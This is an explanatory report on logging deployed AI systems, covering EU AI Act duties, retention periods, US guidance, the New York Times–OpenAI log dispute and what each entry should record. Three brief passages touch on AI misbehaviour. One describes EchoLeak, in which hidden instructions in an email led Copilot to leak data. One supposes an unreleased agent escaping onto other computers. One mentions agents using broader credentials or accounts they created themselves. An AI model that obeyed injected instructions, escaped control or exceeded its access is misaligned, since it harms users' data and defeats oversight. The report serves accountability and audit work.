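# Logging deployed AI systems for audits, risk monitoring and official oversight

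## What an AI decision log is and who uses it

An AI decision log is an automatic, time-stamped record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions, and of related human actions. Lenders, hospitals and operators of driverless cars run systems that make or shape large numbers of decisions, often with no one watching at the time. Engineers search the log afterwards for faults, risk teams look for signs that the system's behaviour has changed, and investigators, regulators and courts use it to find out what happened before someone was harmed. The problem is that the organisation under scrutiny often holds the best evidence about itself, because it normally keeps the log as well as running the system.

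After an error, an organisation usually cannot work out which version of its system was live, who approved the release or why someone changed the system, according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The information is scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and email threads, if anyone recorded it at all.

### A sample entry

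Take an invented lender that uses an AI model to decide 10,000 loan applications a day. A software company supplies the model and the lender runs it. One entry in the log, put into plain words, might look like this:

> 12 March 2026, 10:42:07. Application 58213. Model version 4.2 received: income €31,000, existing debts €9,400, loan requested €12,000. Score 0.47; cut-off 0.50. Decision: refuse. Main reason: debts too high for income. Loan officer 17 opened the case at 11:05 and left the decision unchanged. Refusal letter went out at 11:06.

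Most of the lender's entries would be shorter, because no loan officer would have touched the case.

*An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026), for example, describes a prototype that manages smartphone reminders to help a person sleep. One of its developers tried it on their own data. On each run, the system saves the time, the period of behavioural data it examined, how much data it had, the reminders it reviewed, its decision on each one and its reasoning. The log can also include errors and any settings the system changed. Users can edit the instructions that determine what is logged, which is convenient for a researcher studying their own sleep but would let a lender choose in advance what a later investigator could find.

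With 10,000 applications a day and one entry per application, the invented lender accumulates 1.8 million entries in 180 days. That is about six months, the minimum period for which deployers of high-risk systems must keep logs under the European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the EU AI Act. Reading one entry a minute, eight hours a day, a single person would need 3,750 working days, or about 15 years, to read them all. Anyone who uses the log therefore has to search it, sample it or run software over it.

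### What separates a decision log from other records

A decision log most closely resembles developers' debugging output. While the model was scoring application 58213, the lender's software probably also produced lines such as "credit bureau not responding, second attempt" or "reply took 212 milliseconds". Engineers write these messages to find out why a program is slow or broken, and delete them once the problem is fixed. Such lines may show that the software worked without showing that a person was refused a loan, or why. Tools that track model training have a related limitation. They record datasets, code versions and test scores in detail, but Ojewale and colleagues find them "oriented toward developer needs, not governance". Relabelling these records as audit evidence does not help much. As Tallam (2026) writes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production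 AI Agents*, "Audit is not logging tagged for compliance". On this view, evidence has to be designed from the start for auditors, regulators and the people who respond to incidents.

An audit trail combines a decision log with records of who approved, changed or overrode the system, and the organisation keeps it so that outsiders can check it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its security glossary. One of its definitions of *audit log* is a chronological record of system activities, while one of its definitions of *audit trail* requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events from beginning to end. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, adds that an audit record needs rules on retention, access, integrity and accountability, whereas a log is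 just software output.

The refused loan shows why the difference matters. The decision log contains a score of 0.47 against a cut-off of 0.50, which looks like a routine refusal. Suppose the audit trail shows that an engineer raised the cut-off from 0.45 on 10 March, two days before the refusal. The same application would have passed on the Monday of that week. The log entry is accurate, but someone who read only that entry would not know to ask who authorised the change or whether anyone tested its effect.

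Ojewale and colleagues extend the term further back, to the choice of training data and the approval of the model before release. They also want formal exceptions recorded, such as a manager's decision to waive a required test. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes recording the identity and authority of the person approving an action, the information they saw, what they decided and when, and anything they modified. The sample entry lacks some of this detail. Loan officer 17 left the refusal unchanged, but the entry does not show whether the officer saw the applicant's figures or only a red box marked "refuse".

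Static documents, such as model cards, also differ from decision logs. A model card briefly describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. The card for version 4.2 might give its error rate on test data and warn against using it for business loans. It would contain nothing about application 58213, because the card predates that application. Model cards describe a model at one point in time and are usually compiled by hand at release. They are useful for judging whether the lender should have bought the model, but nearly useless for establishing what the model did on a particular day.

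The usual record of an AI agent's work is a transcript, a step-by-step log of one run that includes the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record that arises from using an AI system, including test scores. One piece of work may need several transcripts. The record format for AI-assisted programming in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) attaches one or more run logs to each saved change in the code, and the paper's example has three logs.

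Decision logs have no common format. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and compared eight of them. Each served a particular purpose, such as clinical compliance or tracing where data came from. None of the eight combined the context and logic of a decision with human overrides, timing, data quality and the handover between systems. Two companies can therefore both keep decision logs that record very different information.

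### Who writes, holds and reads the log

The two main parties are the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Both terms follow *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which also counts an organisation as a provider if it puts a system into service for its own use under its own name. In the example, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender had built its own model, it would be both.

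Software writes nearly all of the log. The provider largely determines what the software can record, and Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk systems from December 2027. The deployer chooses settings, connects the model to its other systems and adds the human steps, such as a loan officer clicking "confirm". A gap in the log may therefore be the fault of either company.

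Who holds the log depends on where the software runs. If the lender runs the model on its own machines, it probably holds all the records. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the lender may hold the application and the answer while the provider holds the technical record of how the model produced that answer. The law allows for this split, since a deployer's duty in the European Commission's text covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Ojewale and colleagues assume that no single organisation controls the whole lifecycle of a large language model, and they want trails that remain usable when each company holds only part of the record.

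The log's regular readers are the company's own engineers, risk managers and compliance staff. An auditor, who may be an employee or an outsider, checks the system against a law, a standard or the company's own rules. A regulator is a public authority with power to demand information or order changes. Both usually see only what the company gives them. The affected person, here the refused applicant, has the most direct interest in the entry but generally the least access to it. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or assist decisions about them, but this notice does not include a copy of the log.

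### Three uses

The most familiar use of a decision log is to examine an event afterwards. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker in Michigan. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

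Video from the bus's cameras could have established on its own that the car went past. The exchange with the remote worker changes the explanation, because it shows that a person made an error after the car hesitated and before it drove past. NTSB does not identify the record that supplied the exchange. Presumably it came from Waymo, a party to the investigation, since a bus camera could not have captured it. A month earlier, Waymo had notified the road safety regulator of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles, so an investigator would also want to know whether this car already had the update. NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the notice in March.

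Continuous risk monitoring uses the log while the system is running, to catch problems before they harm many people. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented but realistic case. A group of hospitals introduces an assistant that drafts visit notes and follow-up plans, which doctors are supposed to check. Several months later, after patients have already waited, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups to abnormal test results and finds that doctors had used the assistant in many of those cases.

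With a suitable log, the hospitals could have checked every week how many drafts left out a follow-up that was needed after the test result, and how many drafts doctors accepted with hardly an edit. A rise in the first number would point to a fault in the assistant, and a rise in the second to doctors who had stopped checking. Dubois and colleagues call such automated searches scanners, and the same scanner can run live or over old records. The hospital check would work only if the log included the doctors' edits as well as the assistant's drafts, because reviewers could not tell from model outputs alone whether a doctor had corrected a bad draft before it went into the patient's file.

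The third use is official oversight, in which a public authority examines whether an organisation is obeying the law across many cases. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) concerns Earnest, a company that used AI models to decide on student loans. The office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups, had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and had sent inaccurate refusal notices. Earnest settled and must now report regularly to the office on its compliance. The announcement does not mention logs, but with entries like the sample above, the office could compare the reason the system recorded for each refusal with the reason in the applicant's letter, and count how many people a given rule had turned away.

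Oversight often starts from much cruder evidence than a log. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into how Waymo cars behave around school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists one report as the basis, a media story about a car in Atlanta, and no reports from the manufacturer. In other cases the company reports the event itself. Waymo notified NHTSA the same day one of its cars struck a child near a school in California in January 2026, and filed the mandatory written report five days later. Such a filing gives the company's account of the event, and a regulator that obtains the log can check that account against it.

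### Five questions about any log

If the refused applicant complains and the lender produces the entry for application 58213, an outsider has five questions to ask, which apply equally to a car, a hospital assistant or an agent's transcript. Did the software record the decision and the officer's review when they happened? Was the entry altered afterwards, for instance to change the score or the reason? Is anything missing, such as an earlier decision on the same application or the change to the cut-off two days before? Can the outsider get the full record in a usable form, or only the extract the lender chooses to hand over? Does the record explain what happened, or does it list the steps correctly and in order without showing what caused them?

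## What the law requires to be logged and how long to keep it

The law partly determines whether the lender has a log entry for application 58213. The EU AI Act explicitly requires logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy, so the invented lender's model counts as high-risk. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI that works as a safety component of a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk.

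### When the EU duties start

Under the amended EU AI Act, the logging duty in Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Many guides still give 2 August 2026, which was the starting date for Annex III systems in the original law. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duty. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

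The lender refused application 58213 on 12 March 2026, almost 21 months before the duty begins, so it would not have broken Article 12 even if it had kept no log. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline.

The Omnibus changed the dates but did not change the wording of Article 12, which is the same in the amended law as in the European Commission's April 2026 copy of the EU AI Act. The related duties to keep logs, share them and report incidents come from the 2024 Act. Companies can check the current wording of these duties in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

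### What Article 12 covers

Article 12 is a rule about design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, so the provider has to build the logging in before it sells the system. The log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
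- helping the provider follow how the system performs after sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The engineer who raised the lender's cut-off from 0.45 to 0.50 may have made a substantial modification. That depends on whether the provider had planned for such changes when it first assessed the system, and on whether the new cut-off affected the system's compliance or changed its intended purpose. If it was a substantial modification, the log should show it. Article 12 does not settle whether individual scores, such as the 0.47, must also be logged. They help the lender monitor its model, but a provider could argue that weekly totals of approvals and refusals are enough for that.

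The law sets a fixed list of log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a street with a watch list. Their logs must contain at least the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose a police camera compares 10,000 faces with a watch list and reports three matches. The log has to contain the three matching images and the names of the officers who checked them, but it can leave out the other 9,997 faces. Leaving them out protects passers-by but limits what an auditor can learn. The auditor can count false matches, but cannot find wanted people whom the camera missed. The auditor also cannot tell whether the camera wrongly matches one ethnic group more often than another, because the log need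 not show how many people from each group walked past.

### What Article 12 leaves open

For every other high-risk system, the provider decides which events are relevant. Article 12 does not require a log to contain each input, each output, the model version or the reason for a decision. It requires the name of the person who reviewed the result only for biometric identification. The sample entry for application 58213 is therefore more detailed than the law clearly requires.

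Article 12 requires a system to be capable of logging, but a deployer might still run it with logging switched off. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for using the system, and Article 13 requires those instructions to explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the instructions tell the lender to leave logging on, switching it off breaks the law. If the instructions are vague, it is less clear whether switching it off is illegal.

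Tamper evidence, meaning a way to detect later changes to the record, is probably optional under the Act. Article 12 does not require it, and its wording would allow the lender to keep logs in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. A regulator could argue that a log that staff can rewrite does not provide the "level of traceability" that Article 12 requires. Article 15 might support that argument, since it requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. But Article 15 is about attacks on the system, and the lender's database administrator is an authorised insider.

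Lawmakers can be more specific. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, requires brokers to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that can re-create the original after a change.

### What the draft standards add

Two technical standards are meant to fill in some of this detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international body supplies the technical content and the European body's draft connects it to the AI Act. That connection matters commercially because once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

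Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. The European standard was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The catalogue page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition. If it is published then, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to work with it before the duty starts.

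The ISO/IEC draft lists three groups of events that should trigger a log entry. The first comes from normal operation and includes software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. The second comes from automated monitoring, such as when a program detects bias or drift in the model's behaviour. The third comes from human oversight. A refused loan would presumably count as the outcome of a user's request, so it is more likely to be logged under this list than under Article 12 alone.

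According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft's details for a log entry centre on errors: their codes, their severity, the failed operation, any retries and the steps to recovery. These details help an engineer whose system has crashed, but are less useful to an applicant refused by a system that was working.

According to VDE, the European draft covers how providers use risk management to choose which events to log, what deployers need for their own monitoring, and what information about logs the instructions should contain. The international draft calls for secure backups and rules on who may read, write or delete entries. It also has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, but its table of contents lists no clause on tamper evidence. Rules on who may delete entries help protect logs from careless employees, but they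 give outsiders little protection against the company, which sets the rules itself.

In their introduction, the drafters acknowledge that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This is a good reason for flexible rules, but it also gives a company an easy excuse when its logs are missing an important event.

### Who must keep the logs, and who can ask for them

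Article 19 requires each provider, and Article 26 each deployer, to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change this period. A bank keeps the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

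When the lender and the software company each hold part of the record, the words "under its control" mean that neither has to keep what the other holds. Unless their contract covers this, both can comply with the law and still be unable to reconstruct the whole decision.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An inspector who arrives in the third year can therefore read how the provider designed version 4.2, but may find no record of how that version handled anyone's case in its first year.

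Under Article 21, a national authority can make a reasoned request for the logs that a provider controls. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. These provisions give authorities legal access only to logs that the company recorded and has not yet deleted.

Logs also help providers meet two continuing duties. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers may supply some of this data. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit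 is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

Evidence needed for these reports can be deleted after the six-month minimum, because the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, while the retention period runs from when the system makes the entry. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant on 12 March 2028 and deletes the entry on 13 September. In October a charity shows that the model has been rejecting applicants of one nationality. The software company now has 15 days to report, but the lender has already deleted the earliest evidence. The company can send an incomplete first report and add to it later, but the deleted entries will still be missing.

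Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authority before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The article has no equivalent rule for the logs.

### General-purpose models and internal testing

Article 12 applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model, such as one that can write letters, summarise reports and produce code, is not high-risk in itself. Its provider must document it under Article 53. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also track, document and report serious incidents under Article 55. Neither article requires an automatic record of what the model was doing when an incident began.

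Under Article 25, someone who uses a general chatbot for a purpose listed in Annex III can become the provider of a high-risk system. If a lender becomes a provider by using the chatbot to decide who is creditworthy, it has to make sure that the system can log events. The company behind the chatbot may have no such duty, even though the model runs on its servers.

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. A developer can therefore argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased agent in its laboratory, however capable the agent is and whatever it does during the test.

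The exemption might not apply, for two reasons. First, it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator might say that an agent is in those conditions once it reaches other people's computers. The developer would answer that the Act means planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not. Second, the EU AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system in the EU, so the research phase may be over if engineers in Paris use an unreleased model for their daily work.

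Article 55 already requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that stem from development, which weakens the claim that the law ignores everything before release. But even if a court rejected the research exemption entirely, Article 12's logging requirement would still not apply to ordinary coding work, because Annex III does not list it. Developers keep detailed transcripts of internal tests mainly by choice.

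### The US approach

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 12, but older record-keeping laws still apply to companies that use AI. The SEC and FINRA, which supervises US brokers, have no retention rules specific to AI, according to a panel of lawyers and compliance executives in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The panel, assembled by the technology firm Red Oak, thought existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

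On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a nine-page memorandum for federal prosecutors on companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026). Prosecutors already look at how well a company polices itself when they decide whether to bring charges, and the memorandum gives them questions to ask about AI.

According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, prosecutors should consider whether an investigator could rely on a company's records to establish what the AI did, what staff told it to do, what they decided and did themselves, and any warnings along the way. They can also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence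 once an investigation began. These questions go further than Article 12 by covering what people told the system to do and which warnings they received. For example, an accurate log of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions would not be enough if nobody could find out who changed the cut-off.

The memorandum also covers zero data retention, an arrangement in which a model provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Companies often have good reasons to want this. A hospital, for example, may not want patients' details stored on a software company's servers, where they could leak. But if the hospital's own software does not save the prompts and outputs either, there may be no record of them. Robinson reports that prosecutors are to ask whether zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept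 other evidence.

A company can meet both concerns by keeping its own copy. The lender could send an application to a model under zero data retention and save the prompt, the answer and the model version in its own log. The lender would still lack the provider's technical records, and an outsider would have no second copy to check the lender's against. Keeping nothing seems easy to defend for a tool that corrects spelling, but much harder for an agent that can move money.

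Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, points out that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular record-keeping procedure. A company does not break the law merely by keeping thin records, but it risks a worse assessment when a prosecutor decides whether to charge it. Good records can also help a company, since prosecutors may give credit to a sound compliance programme that failed to prevent a particular offence, and early detection and self-reporting count in the company's favour. The memorandum is only guidance, which the department may revise, and it is too new for anyone to know how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted prompts to comply with a privacy law.

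Default retention settings may cause trouble sooner than deliberate choices. Robinson (2026) reports in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* that Microsoft's Entra service, which many companies use to control who can sign in to what, keeps sign-in and audit logs for seven days on its free tier and 30 days on paid tiers. Those logs can help show whether an employee or an agent requested access, though they do not record all of the agent's work. A company that discovers a problem six weeks after it happened will have lost the logs from that time unless it copied them elsewhere.

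On 3 December, New York's financial regulator asked firms whether they can tell an AI agent's action from a customer's, and how they keep evidence that the customer authorised the agent's action. Replies are due by 16 February 2027.

Federal agencies follow separate rules, which also leave much to judgement. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt or an answer may become one later, for example if officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it. Even then, an agency may be able to destroy it early if it was only a step towards another record. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise 400 public objections might therefore keep the final memo and discard the summary, if the summary counts as such a step. Nobody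 could then tell from the memo whether the summary had left out the strongest objection. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies which create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

### Choosing how long to keep a log

Companies have to decide how much longer than the legal minimum to keep logs. The obvious comparison is with the time people have to bring a legal claim.

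| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: automatic logs of a high-risk system | At least six months |
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| US Regulation B: records of a consumer credit application | 25 months after the lender tells the applicant its decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act: lawsuit over discrimination | Five years after the violation |
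| EU product liability: claim for injury or damage to property | Three years after the person learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and in general no later than ten years after the product went on the market |

US lenders must keep applications for at least 25 months, but applicants have almost three more years after that to sue. The gap in Europe can be larger. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a faulty medical system could bring a claim years after the hospital was allowed to delete the log.

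Keeping logs for six months is enough to investigate a crash that everyone noticed on the day, but it is short for harm that shows up only in statistics. Discrimination, for example, often takes a long time to surface because each refused applicant sees only one refusal. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of cases, and that person may not start looking until a journalist or regulator raises the issue.

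Storage costs are a weak reason for early deletion in a case like the lender's. If each entry takes two kilobytes, 10,000 entries a day for five years come to about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Agent transcripts can be far larger, and searching them also costs money. For most decisions about people, though, privacy is the main argument against keeping everything.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company collect and use only the personal data that a purpose requires (data minimisation) and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). A log of loan applications contains incomes, debts and sometimes the reasons for a person's financial trouble, so a leak would harm the people in it, including those the lender treated correctly.

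People can also ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions that include data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. If the applicant asks for erasure two months after being refused a loan, and the AI Act's duties apply at that time, the lender can refuse to erase the entries it has to keep. After eight months, the six-month minimum has passed, so the lender needs another reason to keep them, such as a realistic prospect of a legal claim. The possibility that old applications might one day improve the model is unlikely to be enough.

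A sensible policy would be for the lender to keep full entries for the legal minimum, then move names and account numbers into a separate store that only a few people can open, and keep that store until the time for claims has passed. Its risk team could still count refusals by rule and by month without seeing who the applicants were. This is more work than setting a single deletion date, and it becomes harder if the lender protects its log with hashes, because erasing an entry can look like tampering.

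Removing personal details also makes oversight harder. A log that omits applicants' ethnicity may protect their privacy but stop an auditor from finding out whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. The Omnibus eases this conflict somewhat. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data in certain kinds of bias detection.

Every retention policy also needs a way to suspend deletion. When a company receives a complaint or comes under investigation, it has to find the relevant log entries and keep them, even if they are due for deletion. Regulation B requires this of US lenders that know they are under investigation. Deciding which entries are relevant is difficult, especially when the dispute concerns a service with hundreds of millions of users.

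### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of the copying, but OpenAI normally removed conversations from its systems within 30 days after users deleted them. The newspaper and other publishers objected that evidence was being lost, and suggested that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

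On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

Both sides had a reasonable point. The publishers could not say which conversations mattered without seeing them, and once OpenAI had deleted a conversation, no later ruling could bring it back. But to keep a small number of relevant conversations, OpenAI had to store an enormous number of private ones, including some that people had deleted because they regretted writing them.

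OpenAI said that the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, since there was nothing stored to preserve. Such customers pay for this protection. Prosecutors might want to ask about the arrangement, because a court order to preserve records cannot recover a conversation that nobody saved.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an order Judge Wang approved in October. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

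The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. On 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that touched on the case, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. The publishers replied that they needed the rest as well, partly to answer OpenAI's defences and partly to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. Searching for newspaper names can find copied articles, but it can't show what share of all use they represent.

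Judge Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Judge Stein upheld the production order on 5 January 2026. The judges relied on several safeguards: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the material. These safeguards reduce the risk to users but don't eliminate it, because software can miss names, employers and illnesses that people mention in ordinary sentences.

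The sample of 20 million conversations covers December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, so it is missing any that users had deleted and OpenAI had then removed on its normal schedule. The sample will understate how often users got around paywalls if the publishers were right that those users deleted more conversations than others did.

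## Choosing what each log entry records

Article 12 leaves most of a log's contents to the provider, so someone has to choose the fields before anyone knows which entry will matter. A good way to choose is to list the questions an investigator would ask about a disputed case and work back to the fields that would answer them. For the refused loan, the list might look like this:

| Question | What the entry needs |
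|---|---|
| When did each thing happen, and in what order? | Time, time zone and a sequence number |
| Which system made the decision? | Model version, cut-off, instructions to the model and other settings |
| What information did it have? | The full input, including anything the system looked up |
| What did it produce? | Score, decision, reason or text |
| What did it do next? | Each tool call, with its details, result and any error |
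| Who allowed that? | The permission in force, its limits and who granted it |
| What did people do? | The reviewer, what the screen displayed, and any change or override |
| Where is the rest of the record? | Identifiers that match entries in other logs |

The entry for application 58213 lists existing debts of €9,400 but not their source. Suppose the lender's software fetched the figure from a credit bureau. If the log holds only a link to the bureau's report, an investigator who opens the link in June will see the June report, which may list different debts. So the lender has to save its own copy of whatever the system retrieved.

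Log entries can be useless if they leave out details, even when every action has an entry. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Such a log has good coverage, meaning it contains a large share of the relevant events, but nobody can reconstruct the event from it. Standards can also omit such details. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard on agent identity sets seven minimum fields for audit records, which include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

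Permissions are easy to forget because an action that succeeds appears to have been authorized. For example, an agent may have a password to the whole customer database when its task requires only one customer's file. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an investigator needs to know which password the agent used, whose authority it was using and for what task. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging designs commonly record inputs and outputs but less often record permissions or reasoning. Inputs and outputs already pass through the software, but a developer has to deliberately link each permission to an action.

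### One decision, hundreds of steps

A scoring model makes each decision in one step, so a single entry can record the whole decision. Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that reads bank statements, queries the credit bureau, emails the applicant about a missing payslip and then accepts or refuses the application. If the agent misreads the payslip at step 12 and refuses the loan at step 60, an entry for the refusal alone would be accurate but of little use, because it would omit the misreading.

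In the coding-agent sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, an average request took about 8 steps and 11 tool calls, and an average session contained more than 9 requests. That makes roughly 70 steps and 100 tool calls to log per session. The longest 1% of sessions had about 137 requests or more, which at the same rate would mean over 1,000 steps.

Each step in an agent's run needs its own entry, with an identifier for the run and another for the step that led to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging design, also records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, because the software in between may change or block the action. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent's entry points to the request in the first agent's log.

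### What Ezell and colleagues would keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what to keep for investigators. It starts from the possible causes of an incident: a flaw in the system, something in its surroundings, or an error in how the agent handled a task. It then identifies the information that would confirm or rule out each cause.

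One proposal is for developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for the software around it, such as filters and the code that assembles prompts. Each record would include a timestamp, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. Companies would also keep the exact version, settings such as random seeds, and a log of changes to training and the surrounding code for every new version.

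Ezell and colleagues ask for more detail about tool use than most logs record. They say the record should include what the agent tried to do with a tool, what the tool returned, any errors, and the instructions the agent had for using it. It should also show how the agent got access, for example with the user's password or through an account it created itself. They also ask for the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If an agent buys two printers, it may have ordered twice or checked out a cart that already contained one, and the purchase call alone might look the same in both cases.

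EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates why Ezell and colleagues ask for so much information. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public notices describe what could happen but do not explain why the assistant followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the assistant's outputs and reasoning text, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences to find out. However, the reasoning text may not accurately reflect why the model acted as it did.

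Because complete records contain a lot of private material, a company can put a redacted version in an incident report and keep the full record in case an investigator needs it.

### Approvals, waivers and a missing version number

Ezell and colleagues' list mainly covers the system and what it did. Ojewale and colleagues sort the human decisions they want recorded into approvals, waivers and attestations. A waiver is a formal exception that holds only within a set time or scope, and an attestation is a formal statement, for instance that testing is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, the model or release concerned, any conditions, and the supporting documents. Changes to settings, such as the lender's new cut-off, also get entries.

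These entries use the same format as the technical ones, including identifiers for the model, dataset and release. An auditor can then put all the entries on one timeline and check, for example, that an approval came before the release it was supposed to authorise.

In one invented example, a bank's chatbot, BankGPT, answers mortgage questions. The bank adapts a supplier's model, releases it to some web and mobile customers, and updates it over the following months. A customer then complains that the chatbot recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters judged unsuitable. Investigators need the log to show which version answered, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved it for that group of customers.

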